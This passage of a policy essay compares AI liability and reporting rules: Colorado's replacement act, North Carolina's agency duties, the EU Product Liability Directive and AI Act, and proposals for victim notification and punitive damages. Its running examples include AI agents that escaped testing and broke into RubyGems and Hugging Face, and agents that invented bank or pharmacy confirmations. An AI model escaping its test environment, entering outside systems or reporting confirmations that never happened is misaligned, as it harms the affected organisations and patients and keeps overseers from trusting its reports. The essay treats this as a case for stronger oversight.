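| Human review | "If technically feasible" | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation (until 2030) |

Colorado mostly removed duties when it replaced its 2024 act. It did not trade them for a new set of rights, since the 2024 act already gave people notice, correction and an appeal. KUNC's *Colorado’s AI compromise would drop requirement* (2026) reports that Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the replacement "more of a notice bill".

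Technology companies had complained that the 2024 act was too strict and would hold back innovation, while consumer groups thought it too weak. Polis had reservations when he signed it and later set up the working group whose recommendations shaped the replacement. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 act, and the US Department of Justice joined the case. LexBlog attributes the replacement's content mainly to business pressure and the working group, and its speed partly to the lawsuit.

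Of the provisions Colorado gave up, the 90-day report was the most useful for bringing dangerous behaviour to light. But it covered only discrimination, so neither act would have required anyone to report the rent agent's invented bank confirmations.

The replacement does help with attribution. After an adverse decision, a person can ask for the software's name, version and developer, and the sources of the data, as far as the developer has told the deployer. In the worked example, only 5% of the tenants who noticed a false late mark blamed the right system. If notices raised that share to 50%, the chance of at least one complaint would rise from 39% to over 99%. The rejected tenant would benefit only partly, because the landlord's notice would name the screening software and perhaps lead the tenant back to the management company, but would not mention the rent agent.

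Developers must also keep version numbers and change logs for three years. A similar rule might have exposed General Motors' new switch, which had the same part number as the old one.

The act has large gaps. It exempts fraud prevention, and it covers work only where the person is or may become an employee. Uber's automatic blocks on drivers suspected of fraud would probably fall outside it on both grounds. A general-purpose chatbot also falls outside it if nobody markets it for the decisions the act covers and its terms of use forbid that use.

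Someone who never receives a required notice can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue under the act. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming that the attorney general's department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that the department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. What McCubbins and Schwartz call fire-alarm oversight relies on complaints, which saves the overseer from having to search for violations, but responding to those complaints takes more staff than the legislature budgeted for.

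People keep any right to sue they have under older laws, and a company cannot defend itself by showing that it complied with the new act. A notice could therefore provide the first evidence for a discrimination suit, even though the act creates no new right to sue.

### Duties that residents of North Carolina cannot invoke

North Carolina has done roughly the reverse for the AI that its own agencies use. For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) read 49 policy documents from 19 states, including 31 from North Carolina, and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. They recorded whether each North Carolina rule on the state's own systems was in force, and whether it gave residents a right or only an agency a duty.

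Agencies must keep inventories of their AI systems, monitor them and notify people the systems may affect. But the framework that contains the notice duty rules out any enforceable right. If an agency fails to send a notice, it has broken an internal instruction, and the person who should have received the notice can do nothing under that framework. The researchers found no rule in force that gave people a specific right to challenge or correct a state decision made with AI.

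Someone refused public assistance can still appeal under ordinary law. But as Gaikwad and colleagues point out, a person who does not know that AI was involved has little reason to raise it. The appeal might then correct the decision without revealing the software's fault, much as the management company corrected the tenant's record and blamed a clerk.

The interviews suggest that duties came first because a governor can order agencies to list their systems, while enforceable rights need a vote in the legislature and complaint offices need staff. The state's July 2026 plan recommends a feedback channel and staff to handle concerns, but it names no law that would turn them into rights. These findings cover one state as of September 8, 2026, and the researchers may have missed a relevant rule outside the documents they collected.

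### How a developer's duty helps a victim sue in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, including software and AI. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, list the harms the directive adds or extends, including psychological harm, lost data and property damage of any amount. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise after sale while they still control the product, for instance if they fail to supply a security update.

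The directive does not cover money lost through a software error. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agent causes. The tenant who lost a flat because of a false late mark would have no claim either. Nor would Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim compensation under it.

In a different version of the invented confirmation, suppose a home-care app uses an AI agent to check medicine doses with a pharmacy, and safety law requires the app to log what it does. The connection drops, the agent writes that the pharmacy has confirmed the dose, and the patient is poisoned.

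1. The patient shows the court the injury, the confirmation on the screen and the pharmacy's record that it received no request. At this stage the claim only has to be plausible.
2. The court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as logs and test results, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It must protect trade secrets.
3. If the company discloses a test with 11 invented confirmations in 500 runs, the patient has strong evidence of a defect. If the company refuses to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective.
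4. If the app never kept the required logs, the court also presumes a defect, provided that the rule was meant to protect people from this kind of harm. The directive's preamble expressly mentions products that lack the logging the law requires.
5. If the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

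Step 4 matters most for the comparison between rights and duties. A court cannot order a company to hand over logs that do not exist, so without a duty to keep logs, a company could avoid disclosure by recording nothing. The duty makes a missing log count against the company, which then gains much less by avoiding records.

The link is weaker for the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice is voluntary, so breaking it is unlikely to trigger the presumption by itself. Lawyers can also dispute whether the AI Act's duties to assess systemic risk are product safety rules meant to protect an individual patient. The directive applies only to products on the market or in service, so it does not cover a model that a developer only tests. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model.

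#### Three countries ready by late summer

Each member state has to write the directive into national law by December 9. In late summer 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more had published drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt their laws in the autumn, so more states have probably done so since. Until a country passes its own law, a victim there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company.

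Countries also differ in courts' powers to obtain evidence. Denmark's draft would let courts order a company to compile existing information into new documents. Finland's would limit them to existing evidence and would not allow fines to enforce an order. Reed Smith also warns companies that internal legal advice is not protected from disclosure in many member states. Evidence like the warnings of General Motors' in-house lawyers might therefore be easier to obtain in some European courts than in American ones.

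Most countries that had chosen by August were keeping a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer that uses this defence invites questions about what tests were possible, and its own earlier test results could then be the best evidence against it.

Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal and highest courts in these cases. Other victims will be able to read these judgments, but a case that settles early will not produce one.

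#### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume a link between a company's fault and the system's output. It could also have helped with harms outside product liability, such as discrimination, where national law allows a claim. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

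The agent incidents revived the argument, and in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants the law to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act does not let victims of an escaped agent claim compensation, and the Product Liability Directive would not help a company whose systems the agent had entered.

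### What the AI Act gives individuals

Two articles of the AI Act create rights for people outside the industry. Under Article 85, any person or organisation that suspects a breach of the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority, which checks products for compliance. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act, unlike the GDPR, gives the complainant no specific right to go to court if the authority does nothing.

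Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human took part in the decision, so a company could not avoid it simply by adding a human reviewer, as Uber tried to do under the GDPR.

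Neither article does much about general-purpose models. The AI Office supervises the developers of these models, and only firms that build products on the models have a formal right to complain to the Office about them. The company that made the rent agent could use that right, but the tenant could not. Products such as ChatGPT, where one company makes both the model and the product, are a partial exception because the AI Office can act as the market surveillance authority for the product. Article 86 is narrower still. It does not cover a chatbot that invents a murder, because the chatbot has made no decision about anyone. For a credit decision, the explanation comes from the lender, who may know little about the underlying model.

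The main rules for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU institutions agreed in May to delay them. The Commission had proposed December 2, 2027 as the latest date for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit. Article 86 is separate from them, but it covers only systems that count as high-risk, so it will probably have little effect before the main rules apply.

The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on time, in August 2026. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called them a key milestone in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Europe can therefore enforce duties on developers well before the matching rights for individuals will be of much use.

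### Does liability make developers less candid?

All these links between duties and lawsuits have a possible drawback. If a developer expects what it reports to reach a claimant's lawyer, it may write vaguer reports or look less hard for faults.

Aviation deals with this problem through a confidential channel. Since 1976 NASA, the US space agency, has collected reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers and others through its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must report accidents to investigators separately.

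The system reveals hazards that might otherwise go unmentioned, though voluntary reports cannot show how common those hazards are. It would suit AI companies' employees better than the companies themselves. An engineer at OpenAI who disagreed with the decision to let the test continue on June 27 could have used such a channel. It would be hard to hide which company had sent a report, since only a few developers run experiments with more than a thousand agents.

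Research is mixed on whether lawsuits make companies disclose more. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, studied 827 US cases in which investors sued companies over their disclosures. The companies did not disclose more afterwards, and if anything disclosed less. But Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, compared companies before and after legal changes that raised or lowered the threat of such suits. Companies published more earnings forecasts when the threat rose and fewer when it fell.

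One explanation is that investors can sue over bad news that a company kept quiet, so silence is risky too. Someone injured by a chatbot, however, normally sues over the injury, and the developer's silence may only make the injury harder to prove. Liability is therefore more likely to encourage candour if the law also penalises concealment.

Hospitals offer a closer comparison, because they too face claims for injuries. In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts. This suggests that admitting a fault does not necessarily lead to a large increase in claims, although the study had no comparison group and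 other changes in Michigan may explain part of the drop.

Defenders of liability also reply that a company cannot choose silence when the law requires a report. The law can also restrict how claimants use the report. In US aviation cases, claimants cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence, but they can use its factual findings. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's candid analysis of why an agent escaped while leaving the logs available to victims. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public records requests, although that alone does not stop a claimant from requesting the developer's copy.

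These measures reduce the problem but do not remove it. General Motors had to send its dealer bulletins to the regulator, so it avoided the word "stall" in them. OpenAI's admissions about its agents have appeared in several states' lawsuits, which may make other developers more cautious. But OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack when no law required it to, even though claims were foreseeable. The evidence supports protecting honest analysis and punishing concealment more severely than a fault the developer reports promptly, but it does not justify giving developers immunity.

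### Three proposals

#### Telling the affected party

The simplest proposal is to make developers notify any person or organisation whose systems their agents have entered or misused. The GDPR already requires companies to tell people about data breaches that put them at high risk. A notice, unlike a confidential report to an authority, reaches someone who has a strong reason to investigate and may hold evidence the developer lacks. Hugging Face and OpenAI established the source of the July attack within hours of comparing their findings.

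A developer cannot report an attack it has not noticed, and it may delay notifying a victim if the notice could lead to a lawsuit. The deadline should therefore start when the developer has good reason to suspect that its agent entered an outside system, not when it finishes investigating. Victims should also get the relevant logs, or at least a promise that the developer will keep them.

Notices work less well for false statements. OpenAI could not easily notify everyone ChatGPT has invented something about, because it would first have to check billions of private conversations, and some people would probably object more to that search than to the error.

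#### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil addresses an extreme form of Shavell's judgment-proof problem. If an AI system caused a large enough disaster, no company could pay for it, and there might be no functioning court to award damages. Weil therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases where the same conduct could have led to catastrophe.

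In simplified form, the extra sum in each case is p × H ÷ n, where p is the probability of the catastrophe, H is the harm that nobody could be made to pay for, and n is the number of smaller cases that courts can expect from the same risk. Suppose a developer's method of testing agents carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of $1 trillion in uncompensated harm, and five victims of smaller incidents are likely to win in court. The expected harm is $100 million, so the extra sum in each case would be $20 million. Weil would also adjust the sum according to how far preventing the smaller harm would reduce the larger risk.

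The prospect of $20 million could persuade a victim with small losses, such as RubyGems, to sue. But the larger sum would also give developers more reason to conceal incidents, unless courts reduced it for developers that promptly notified the victim.

The greatest difficulty is estimating p. The extra sum would be $2 million if p were 1 in 100,000 and $200 million if p were 1 in 1,000, and experts' estimates of AI risks differ by at least a factor of 100. American courts also usually require malicious or reckless conduct before they award punitive damages, and the Supreme Court has limited how far these can exceed the actual loss. Weil's proposal would therefore need changes in the law. Even with those changes, near misses that injured nobody would produce no claim.

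#### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to go beyond SB 53's reporting rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stronger security requirements. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier.

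The request addresses a weakness in SB 53, which does not penalise a developer for failing to discover an incident. But a monitoring duty alone would not be enough, as OpenAI's response to the June 27 alert showed. Unless California also lowers the threshold for reporting, a developer could detect an escape without telling anyone outside the company.

Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports the suspicion that OpenAI wants to burden its competitors. OpenAI admits that its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and smaller companies may be less able to afford such costs. California could answer this objection by applying the monitoring duty only to the large developers already subject to SB 53's main duties. A company's self-interest is a reason to examine the details of its proposal, but it does not make monitoring less useful.

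### The five questions

No AI case had been decided under any of these new laws by early December 2026. The answers below are therefore about a hypothetical case in which OpenAI already had duties to monitor agents and notify victims in May 2026, when its agents attacked RubyGems.

1. **Who would have noticed first?** OpenAI might have, since its agents reached RubyGems six days before Mend raised the alarm. That assumes the monitoring covered the agents involved and that staff understood what they saw.
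2. **How long would it have taken?** With a 72-hour deadline from the first good reason for suspicion, RubyGems could have had a notice by the middle of May. It actually waited until September.
3. **Who would have attributed the behaviour?** OpenAI would have done so from its own records, without relying on researchers who happened to have studied a disused wiki.
4. **What would have become public?** RubyGems could have published the notice, unless the law made it confidential. A report to an authority alone might have stayed secret.
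5. **What would have changed?** RubyGems could have looked for stolen keys while it still had the access logs, and perhaps fixed the flaw before July. OpenAI would have had a documented warning about its agents two months before they entered Hugging Face's systems.
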